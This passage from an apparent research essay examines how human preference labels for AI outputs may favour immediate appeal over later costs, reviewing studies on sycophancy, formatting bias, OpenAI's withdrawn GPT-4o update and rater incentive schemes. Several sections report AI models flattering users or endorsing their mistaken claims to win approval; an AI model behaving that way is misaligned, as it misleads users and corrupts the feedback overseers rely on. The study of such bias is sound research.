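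People can have good reasons to change their opinion after seeing an outcome. A rater who never noticed the fifth column learns something about script A when it breaks. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Whether the outcome should affect a rater's answer also depends on how the question is worded. It should affect the answer to "Which script do you wish you had used?" but not to "Which script was the better choice, given what you knew?"

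To measure outcome bias, the researcher can tell every rater that the supplier has a 20% chance of inserting a column, then decide at random whether it does. If raters whose script broke think worse of the original choice than raters whose script kept working, luck has affected their judgment. Making the rework certain removes this bias from the main experiment, although raters may still give more weight to a repair they have just finished than to one they only read about.

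Outcome bias would make raters seem more impatient than they were if the researcher used reversals to estimate a deferred-cost weight. In the paired table, the log-odds of preferring script B are 0.20 at delivery and 0.85 afterwards. Treating the later figure as the full weight of the rework gives a relative weight of 0.20/0.85, or 0.24, at delivery. If a fresh memory of the repair added five percentage points to script B's later share, the correct weight would be 0.32.

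Hindsight bias causes more trouble when researchers ask raters to recall their earlier judgments. A rater who gave script A a 10% chance of failing may remember saying 40% once it has failed, and may sincerely claim to have noticed the flaw all along. Researchers should record raters' estimates at delivery instead of asking for them after the repair.

### The results of the output nobody used

An owner who uses script A sees its consequences but never sees how script B would have done. Likewise, a chatbot user who writes back to complain about an answer they had liked never sees how a different answer would have turned out. Learning the outcome of the rejected option can change how people judge a decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 15.1 when they learned that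 the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300.

Even an accurate record of losses can mislead if users choose their own script. Suppose half of all owners are careful and lose two hours when script A breaks, while the careless half lose six. If everyone used script A, the average loss would be four hours. But if careful owners tend to choose script B, so that three-quarters of script A's users are careless, the average recorded loss is five hours, which makes script A look worse than it is.

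Random assignment solves this problem. Raters say which script they prefer, and a random draw then decides which one they use. The researcher can set the draw to give raters their preferred script 80% of the time, so that their choice still matters. Of every 100 raters who prefer script A, about 80 use A and 20 use B. When averaging the results, the researcher counts each of the 20 four times as heavily as each of the 80, so that both groups represent all 100. Reddinger found that present bias is stronger when a choice is certain to take effect, which is a reason not to go much below 80%.

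Assigning each rater one script allows a fair comparison of the two scripts' consequences and later ratings, but to find out whether individual raters reverse their preferences, the researcher needs to show them both results. This is fairly easy with code, because the researcher can run both scripts on the same supplier files and show every rater what each produced and how long each repair took. It is harder with a memo, because the bank will read only one version, and the researcher would have to ask a second bank employee to respond to the other.

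Leaving out the alternative can also affect training. Liang and colleagues describe a chatbot trained with hindsight that told a shopper about a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks but didn't mention a $770 one that also had them. The shopper bought the more expensive model, which met the requirement, so someone who saw only that outcome would have had no reason to complain.

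## Looking for a bias toward immediate appeal in existing datasets

The experiments described so far all need new raters. Researchers can also search existing preference labels for signs that raters favor outputs that look good when delivered. Such a search can reveal a bias toward immediate appeal, but not a discount rate.

### What the datasets contain

Preference datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and labels, so they lack the later costs and dates that a discount rate requires.

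Labels can't reveal even a taste for immediate appeal unless the responses in a pair differ in relevant ways. If both scripts always take the price from the fifth column, the labels can't show what raters think of doing that. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that the differences between responses depend on how developers produce them. In PRISM, which has answers from 21 models, paired responses vary in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these vary more in content.

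### Scoring appeal and later cost

A researcher can search a dataset in three steps:

1. Score each response for surface appeal, such as its length or formatting, and for how much trouble it is likely to cause later.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the differences in both scores.
3. Measure the real later costs of a subset of responses and compare them with the scores.

The regression is

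ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + a·(difference in appeal) − k·(difference in later cost)

where P is the chance that a rater chooses the first response, and α allows for a habit of choosing whichever comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher measures both differences in standard deviations and finds that a is 0.40 and k is 0.05. A response that is one standard deviation more appealing then wins 60% of the time, while one that is one standard deviation costlier wins 49% of the time. Raters seem to care about appeal and hardly at all about later costs.

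A poor cost score could produce the same result. If the score had a correlation of 0.2 with the real costs, the estimate would be about 0.05 for raters whose true k is 0.25. Measuring some real costs guards against this mistake and gives the score a unit. If real costs rise by half an hour for each standard deviation of the score, k is 0.10 per hour (0.05 / 0.5), provided the score's errors are unrelated to what raters like. The researcher still can't turn this into a discount rate, because the dataset has no equivalent cost today for comparison and no date that raters knew about.

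*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first two steps. Clinicians chose between pairs of AI answers to medical questions and also scored each answer for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. The researchers then tried to predict 5,168 of these choices from different groups of scores, and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. All the scores together gave 0.731.

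Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small and the two groups of scores overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by about 0.18, compared with about 0.14 for the reverse. They also count completeness as a surface feature, but it is hardly superficial in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous.

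They also report that in 46% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. It scored lower in only 4%, so most of the 46% were ties, in which the clinician had no safer answer to choose. They acknowledge that their scores don't measure downstream outcomes, so the third step is missing.

Scores can also fail to measure what their names suggest. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants, who had first said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality and safety. The paper used a text measure designed for each quality. Participants who prioritized a quality didn't favor responses that scored higher on its measure, but they did favor responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong in that quality.

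A researcher with only the text measures might have concluded that people's stated priorities are unrelated to their ratings. Checking scores against people's perceptions isn't enough for problems that appear later either, because those perceptions leave out any flaws the raters missed.

### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with users can please them immediately but harm them later if they act on a mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the human labels. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive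 features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

In a separate test, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and one that corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The misconceptions were someone else's and the workers couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the wrong answer, they had probably missed the error rather than simply enjoyed the flattery.

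Agreeing with the user is only a problem when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
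|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases in which the user was right, where agreeing does no obvious later harm. The last column is the best evidence of appeal that works against the user's interests, and its values differ sharply across datasets.

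Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role matters. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people asking their own questions, while HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who judged responses as if they had written the requests. For example, someone asking about their own quarrel may be especially pleased to hear that they were right.

### Length and formatting

Formatting is easier to score than agreement because a program can count it. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. They reconstructed the text each user could see when voting and controlled for which models had written the answers.

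An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for other formatting. Controlling for length and language features as well reduced the figure to 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Greater length raised the odds by 8%, and a more varied vocabulary by 17%. For requests that seemed to involve code, bold text raised the odds by 28% and code blocks by 13%, but those estimates didn't account for length and relied on an untested method of sorting the prompts.

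These effects are modest, and they don't show that anyone chose a worse answer because it looked better. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the dataset, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully before they vote. Bold text may partly determine which sentences those users read.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Counting bold text or scoring agreement tests only ideas the researcher already had, whereas Movva and colleagues used a program to find the features. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one response's list from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, which is a small neural network that describes each pair using a few features from a larger set, here about four of 32. A language model then described each feature in words after reading pairs where its value was high. A logistic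 regression estimated each feature's effect on the vote, controlling for length.

Several of the features they found could represent immediate appeal:

- In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's win rate by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14.
- In Community Alignment, an optimistic answer that left out criticism gained 12 points.
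- In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text gained 19 points.

A clarifying question takes the user a minute to answer and may prevent hours of rework, so impatient raters would dislike such questions. But patient raters would also dislike unnecessary ones, and the labels don't show which questions would have saved work.

In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts, but the drop alone could easily be misread as indifference to the distant future.

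The features their method found predict the labels well, recovering on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. The method would probably still miss the difference between the two price-file scripts, because a reference to the fifth column barely changes a script's overall meaning. They also removed most coding and math questions from the data, since those have objectively correct answers.

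### Adding later costs to old code pairs

Code may be the easiest output to attach a later cost to, because a researcher can return to an old pair and use both versions. No published study seems to have done this with code that raters had already compared. There are at least three ways to do it:

| Method | Example with the price-file scripts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Insert a column in a supplier's file and run both scripts | The researcher has to guess which changes are realistic |
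| Scan | Search both scripts for fixed column numbers | A warning doesn't show how many hours the flaw will cost |
| Extend | Have developers or a coding agent add a new supplier to each script | Developers' time is expensive, and an agent may easily fix flaws that delay people |

A researcher could scan every pair, re-run those that have enough of the original files, and pay developers to extend a random sample. The researcher could then check how well the scores from scanning and re-running predict the hours developers spend. Many votes on code concern short fragments, such as those from Copilot Arena, which can't be run without the rest of the program.

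Suppose that in 300 old pairs, one script survives the new column and the other breaks, and raters chose the survivor in 156 of them. That is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 58%. If the scripts that break are usually shorter, raters may have given the flaw some weight but liked brevity more, so the regression should include length. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Some datasets also contain early reactions to the output. In 11% of the Compar:IA comparisons, the conversation continued after the vote, and the later messages may include complaints. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to find complaints in ordinary conversations with AI. A second model classified about 48% of them as applying to anyone asking the same question, and the rest as reflecting things like personal taste.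 These complaints could help validate a cost score, but they would miss any problem that appeared after the conversation ended.

### Approval and regret in rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in a much larger dataset of more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier identified conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. The researchers call this risk disempowerment potential. The classifier also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as when a user regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

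| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted on distorted values, or against their own values | Substantially lower |
| Signs that the user had adopted and acted on false beliefs | Higher |

These data don't show that users approve of this advice at first and change their minds after acting on it, because the rows describe different conversations. The users who regretted sending a message may have disliked Claude's advice from the start, and other users may have been happy both before and after. A researcher needs two judgments from the same person to show a preference reversal, but each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation. The data also lack the alternative responses that users might have preferred.

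The method also partly explains the low ratings in the second row. The classifier often recognized these cases because the user had expressed regret, and users who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up.

The high ratings given when people acted on false beliefs are more informative. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can come to believe something false without realizing it. Such a person doesn't know about any later harm, so their approval is better evidence that they missed a flaw than that they were impatient.

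Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (or reward model) favored disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer to each. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall. The model therefore neither amplified nor corrected for the preference in the thumbs data.

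### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how this kind of feedback can mislead a developer during testing as well as training. OpenAI says the thumbs data and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but it believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

Before a release, OpenAI also gives promising models to a small number of users and examines their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like flattery at first, a flattering model will do well on these measures too. A test with a delayed rating would be more likely to expose the problem.

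The episode is a reason to be wary of short-term feedback, but it doesn't measure impatience. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the thumbs signal may not explain all of its flattery. Users may also have tired of the flattery without suffering any later harm.

### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

Random assignment can show whether an assistant's behavior causes people to rate it differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create four versions of the same AI model. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth received no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on benchmark questions, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the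 version without special instructions and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the four assistants. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accuracy-first assistant and 4.41 with the one that had no special instructions. People also found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful than any of the others. Making the assistant more agreeable than usual didn't significantly improve its ratings.

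Another 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four assistants. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. After adjusting for first drafts, people who used the accuracy-first assistant scored 0.03 points higher on their final emails than people who used the version without instructions. The 95% confidence interval was −0.13 to 0.18, so any benefit was probably small.

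These results show that people can like a more accurate assistant less, but not that they neglect later harm. The accuracy figures came from benchmark questions, the satisfaction ratings from one group of participants, and the emails from another. No participant is known to have lost anything because an agreeable assistant misled them. If the accuracy-first assistant had produced much better emails and its users had still disliked it, the case that they undervalued its help would be stronger. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed with them.

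### Other explanations for the same patterns

Surface appeal may be part of what makes an answer good. Bold text can help readers find the main point, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing the effect of formatting from Compar:IA's ranking of AI models. If formatting only misled voters, the adjusted ranking should match the models' scores on capability tests more closely. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with a broad index of capabilities, compared with 0.72 for the original, and its correlations with the six other tests were also slightly lower. Since the adjustment didn't improve the match, it may have removed useful information along with any bias, though none of the differences was statistically clear.

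Capability tests don't measure whether an answer was useful to the person who asked. A more direct test would take one answer, vary only its formatting with the rewriting methods used for matched pairs, and have people use each version. If the version with bold text saved them time, its appeal would be at least partly justified.

Raters also select themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that half of users are satisfied after a flattering conversation, and the same share are satisfied after an ordinary one. After flattering conversations, 4% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, while after ordinary ones both figures are 3%. Thumbs-up would then make up 67% of the ratings for flattering conversations and 50% for ordinary ones, even though users are equally satisfied with both. A developer could check for this by asking a random sample of users for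 a rating and encouraging as many as possible to answer.

Some labels may not reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. A researcher who finds a bias toward immediate appeal should therefore check whether it persists among annotators who give consistent answers.

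In other datasets, AI models produce the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind RLHF, contrasts the human labels in HH-RLHF with the AI labels in UltraFeedback. A bias in UltraFeedback can't be evidence of human impatience. The instructions given to AI judges can also bias a model toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose grading criteria emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played down those values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so typical criteria may have a smaller one.

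AI judges may also overlook serious flaws. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. They then selected cases in which only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault. A strong AI judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. The judge could declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A separate AI judge had labeled which answers were fixed, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on a sample of these conversations. Still, the results suggest that an AI judge can easily prefer an answer that leaves the user's problem unsolved.

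The search for immediate appeal could have the same weakness if a language model scores the later drawbacks. A model that fails to detect the fifth-column problem will give both price-file scripts the same score. The regression then couldn't detect raters who noticed the problem and chose script B because of it.

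## Paying raters according to later outcomes

The people who labeled existing datasets were generally paid the same whether or not the outputs they chose caused trouble later. A researcher can change this by tying part of each rater's pay to the amount of rework their chosen outputs later need. This can serve as a test, because if the labels change, raters could have given rework more weight before and didn't. Researchers can also use it to collect better labels for training. No published study seems to have paid raters of AI outputs this way, so the scheme below is a proposal, and its figures are illustrative.

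### A bonus that depends on rework

1. The rater chooses between the two price-file scripts, which take equally long to set up.
2. A random draw gives the owner the chosen script 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time, so that the researcher sees how both turn out.
3. After 90 days, the researcher records the hours of rework.
4. If the owner received the rater's choice, the rater earns $10 minus $2.50 for each hour of rework. Otherwise the rater earns a fixed $5.

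Script A's four hours of rework reduce the $10 bonus to zero. A rater who chooses script B therefore earns $9 on average (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $5), and one who chooses script A earns $1. Without the fixed $5, the bonus would depend on whichever script the owner received, and if the draw were 50–50, raters would earn the same on average whatever they chose.

The researcher randomly assigns raters to this bonus or to flat pay of about the same average amount. Some raters in each group also read the note about the flaw. The shares choosing script B might be:

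| What raters know | Flat pay | Bonus tied to rework |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scripts | 52% | 60% |
| The flaw and its later cost | 64% | 72% |

The choice model predicts the rise from 64% to 72% if s is 1 per hour, raters value their time at $20 an hour, and they treat the $8 as worth $7.50 because it arrives late. The bonus made the owner's rework cost these raters money too, but taught them nothing new.

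If only 14% of unaided raters noticed the flaw, however, as in the earlier example, the bonus would raise their share to just 53%. Reaching 60% requires about 45% to notice, so the bonus must have led many raters to look harder and find a flaw they could have found under flat pay. Neither increase measures impatience, because the bonus adds a private cost to whatever weight raters already gave the rework.

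A researcher who uses the bonus to collect labels should also deduct money for set-up time. Otherwise a rater would earn more by choosing script B even if it took ten hours longer to set up. If the researcher deducts $2.50 for each hour of set-up or rework, a rater who cares only about the bonus will accept up to four hours of set-up to avoid four hours of rework. The labels then reflect a level of patience that the researcher has chosen. A researcher who thinks the owner would discount later hours by 10% could deduct $2.25 for each hour of rework instead.

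### When the bonus arrives

When a bonus is delayed, its value to the rater depends on the rater's own impatience about money. At a discount rate of 30% a year, $10 paid in 90 days is worth $10 / 1.30^(90/365) today, or about $9.37. With the present-bias factor of 0.78 from the worked example, it is worth about $7.30.

The 30% is realistic. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of experiments, puts the average at 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. The β of 0.78 is probably too low for money. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* estimates β from 86 studies at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. With a β of 0.938, the bonus would be worth about $8.80.

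Differences in payment delay between groups can distort the results. Suppose the rework is due today for one group and in 90 days for another, and the researcher pays each group as soon as the result is known. The $8 at stake is worth $8 to the first group but, with β at 0.78, only about $5.85 to the second. The second group would choose script B less often even if it cared just as much about the owner's rework, and an analyst could mistake impatience about money for impatience about rework.

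Paying every group on day 90 removes this difference, because the $8 is then worth $5.85 to everyone. Raters on flat pay should wait until day 90 too. Raters still discount the bonus, so a researcher who wants it to be worth as much to them as $10 today would have to offer about $13.70.

Short delays in payment may have little effect on effort. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to alternately press two keys for ten minutes. Workers who would receive their bonus two or four weeks later pressed slightly less than those paid promptly. The estimate of β was about 1, with a wide confidence interval, while the median surveyed expert had expected 0.76. Ninety days is a much longer wait, and raters may also doubt that the researcher will still be paying by then.

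### Paid forecasts

A bonus for low rework doesn't show whether a particular rater missed the flaw. Once the choice is final, the researcher can ask how many hours of rework each script will need in the next 90 days, and pay for accuracy:

payment = $5 − $0.25 × (forecast − actual hours)²

This is a proper scoring rule. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines such a rule as one under which people can't expect to score higher by reporting something other than their true beliefs. Suppose a rater thinks script A is equally likely to need four hours of rework or none:

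| Forecast | Payment if no rework | Payment if four hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | $5.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 hours | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 3 hours | $2.75 | $4.75 | $3.75 |
| 4 hours | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 |

The best forecast is two hours, the average of what the rater expects. A rule that penalized the absolute error instead of the squared error would reward forecasting the median. A rater who saw a 20% chance of four hours of rework, and otherwise none, would then do best by forecasting zero, the same forecast as a rater who had missed the flaw.

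DellaVigna and Pope paid for their experts' forecasts using a squared-error rule. Five people drawn at random each received $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error. They decided against paying only the most accurate forecasters because a contest can encourage people to take risks. Delayed payment is less of a problem for forecasts than for choices, because delay reduces the value of every possible payment by the same proportion, so the best forecast stays the same.

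Like the unpaid estimates described earlier, paid forecasts help separate missed flaws from accepted ones:

| Choice | Forecast for script A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Script A | About 4 hours | The rater knowingly accepted the rework |
| Script A | About 0 hours | The rater missed the flaw, or doubted it would matter |
| Script B | About 4 hours | The rater avoided the rework |
| Script B | About 0 hours | The rater preferred script B for another reason |

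Some raters in the first row may have found the flaw only when they looked again to answer the forecast question. The researcher can check this by letting everyone revise their choice after forecasting, while keeping the original label. If 30 raters chose script A and forecast about four hours, and 20 of them switch to B, perhaps only the other ten had knowingly accepted the rework.

Forecasts also help estimate the discount because they measure what the rater noticed and believed about later outcomes. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.25 on four hours of rework implied a rate of about 555% a year. If the rater forecasts only 2.5 hours, the weight on the expected rework is 0.40, and the rate falls to about 370%. The remaining discount reflects the rater's impatience and how much they care about the owner's time.

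### Forecasts that decide which script the owner gets

A developer might want to give the owner whichever script has the lower forecast, but raters could then gain by lying to steer the choice towards a script whose rework is easier to predict. Suppose a rater is sure that script A will need four hours of rework, and thinks a new version of script B is equally likely to need none or six. With honest forecasts of four and three hours, the owner gets script B and the rater earns $2.75. If the rater instead forecasts five hours for script B, the owner gets script A, which is the worse script, and the rater earns the full $5 because the forecast of four hours is exactly right.

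This happens because only the chosen script's outcome becomes known. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that ordinary proper scoring rules don't produce honest forecasts in this situation. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which cites work by Chen and Kash, a rule can be strictly truthful only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

With an 80–20 draw, the researcher can divide the squared error for each script by the probability that the owner would get that script. This multiplies the squared error by 1.25 for the likelier script and by 5 for the other. On average, the rater pays the same penalty as if the researcher had tested both scripts, so forecasting honestly is again the rater's best strategy. The larger penalties can exceed $5, so the starting payment has to be higher. With code, it is simpler to run both scripts on the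 same files and score both forecasts.

Raters may also have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who would otherwise distort their forecasts to get the decision they want. A rater who earns more when the owner has less rework has a similar incentive. The researcher can avoid most of the problem by fixing the choice first and not letting the forecast affect which script the owner gets. Paying for either the choice or the forecast, picked at random, also stops raters from hedging one against the other.

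### Whether bonuses change ratings

Bonuses improve only some kinds of annotation. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid workers $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling errors. Workers who could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that others had found caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus, but so did workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally. Raters in the flat-pay group should therefore earn about as much as those with a bonus.

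Ho and colleagues also found that workers caught 1.5 fewer errors when they were guaranteed the basic payment for finding just one. Workers apparently worry that a requester will reject poor work, so even flat pay depends partly on performance. Raters of AI outputs who had the same worry would favor looking for flaws that a reviewer can see right away.

Across four tasks, bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. A researcher can check this with a short test before setting up a 90-day scheme. If unaided raters choose script B no more often with half an hour than with seven minutes, a bonus probably won't help them find the flaw. The bonus also has to be large enough to notice, and *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) recommends pilot studies to see how participants respond.

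In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy didn't make people more accurate or meaningfully change how often they corrected an AI. They paid 2,784 people £1.95 each to check AI-suggested figures against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, and told half of them that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75.

For someone with an average chance of winning it, the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. People caught 82% of the planted spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, which supports the last explanation for the harder errors. The fifth-column flaw probably resembles those harder errors.

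Even very large payments may not overcome this difficulty. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes in reasoning tasks a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. People took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better, if at all. So if outcome pay leaves the unaided share at 52%, that wouldn't show that raters don't care about rework. If the bonus changes the informed raters' choices but not the unaided raters' choices, the unaided raters probably can't find the flaw.

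### Learning from results

Outcome pay also gives raters feedback. A rater who earns nothing because script A broke may start looking for fixed column numbers in other scripts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI assistant that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. On a fifth question, the assistant argued against a correct answer the student had been confident about.

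| Feedback after each question | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Only the students who learned the correct answers became more wary of the bad assistant. The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, reflect many other causes, or never come. A script that breaks after 90 days is an example of late feedback.

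The experiments varied feedback but not pay, so they don't show that outcome pay would work. They suggest that its benefits could come from raters seeing the results. If researchers use outcome pay to test what raters already knew, they should withhold all results until raters finish labeling. If they want to improve labels, they should share results as early as possible and include a group that sees the results but receives flat pay. If that group improves as much as the raters paid by outcome, the bonus is unnecessary.

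### Luck, gaming, drop-out and cost

The $8 difference assumes that the supplier is certain to insert a column. If the chance is 20%, choosing script B earns $1.60 more on average. Uncertainty may weaken the incentive further. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, participants put in less effort for a 1% chance of earning a dollar per 100 points than for a guaranteed cent per 100 points, scoring an average of 1,896 compared with 2,029.

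Owners also differ in how quickly they repair a script. If their repair times have a standard deviation of two hours, a rater's bonus will vary by about $5 for reasons the rater can't control. Basing the bonus on the average of 25 owners with the same script reduces this variation to $1 without reducing the reward for a good choice. If the bonus can't fall below zero, a script that needs ten hours of rework costs the rater no more than one that needs four.

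Raters may also learn to choose outputs that merely score well. A script that the owner never uses needs no rework, and one that breaks on day 91 needs none before the 90-day cut-off. The researcher should count the work that the owner had to do without a usable script, and should not tell raters the exact cut-off date. A few checks after six months or a year would show whether raters were favoring scripts that fail later.

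Drop-out is less serious than in a study that asks for a second judgment, because the researcher can send the bonus automatically and raters don't have to return. When Beck and colleagues invited people who had completed a survey to do an annotation task a week later, only 39% did it. But people who dislike waiting for money may decline to take part, so everyone should learn the payment date before the researcher assigns them to groups.

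Collecting the outcomes costs far more than the bonuses. If 60% of 1,000 raters choose script B, the bonuses come to about $5,800. The draw gives script A to about 440 owners, who lose 1,760 hours in total. Running the scripts on test copies of the files avoids harming real businesses, but someone still has to do the repairs and record the time.

### Bonuses based on known answers

With matched pairs, the researcher can avoid the wait by measuring how much rework a flaw causes before any rater sees it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyzes a contract in which annotators receive basic pay plus a bonus for passing a performance test. In this setting, the test could consist of pairs for which other developers have already done and timed the rework, mixed in with ordinary pairs. The researcher could pay the bonus the same day, so raters' impatience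 about money would hardly matter.

This works only for flaws the researcher already knows about. If every test pair contains a fixed column number, raters will learn to look for column numbers and may overlook other flaws. The researcher needs test pairs with many kinds of flaw, and some real 90-day outcomes to reveal the flaws those pairs leave out.

### Predicting rework from early signs

When nobody knows the answer in advance, a researcher can try to predict it from what happens soon after delivery. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, which is the expected long-term outcome given those measurements:

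index = E(rework after 90 days | early measurements, facts known beforehand)

For example, records of older scripts might show that expected rework is 0.5 hours plus 0.03 hours for every minute a developer needs to make a small test change in the first week. A script that takes 20 minutes to change then has an index of 1.1 hours, and one that takes 60 minutes has an index of 2.3. The researcher could use these predictions to pay bonuses on day seven.

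*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. No unmeasured factor may influence both which version people receive and the later outcome. The version must affect the later outcome only through what the early measurements capture. The relationship between the early measurements and the later outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new study.

Flaws that cause problems only later easily violate the second assumption, because the output works at first. If the test change is to rename a product, scripts A and B will take equally long to update and get the same index. The early measurement has to use a change that exposes the flaw, such as inserting a column.

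*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared similar predictions, made from 14 days of data at Netflix, with results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the early predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later results showed were worth launching.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but that changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. When Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one for clickbait, for a group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Outputs that look good at delivery but cause rework later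 are more like this exception than like a typical product change.

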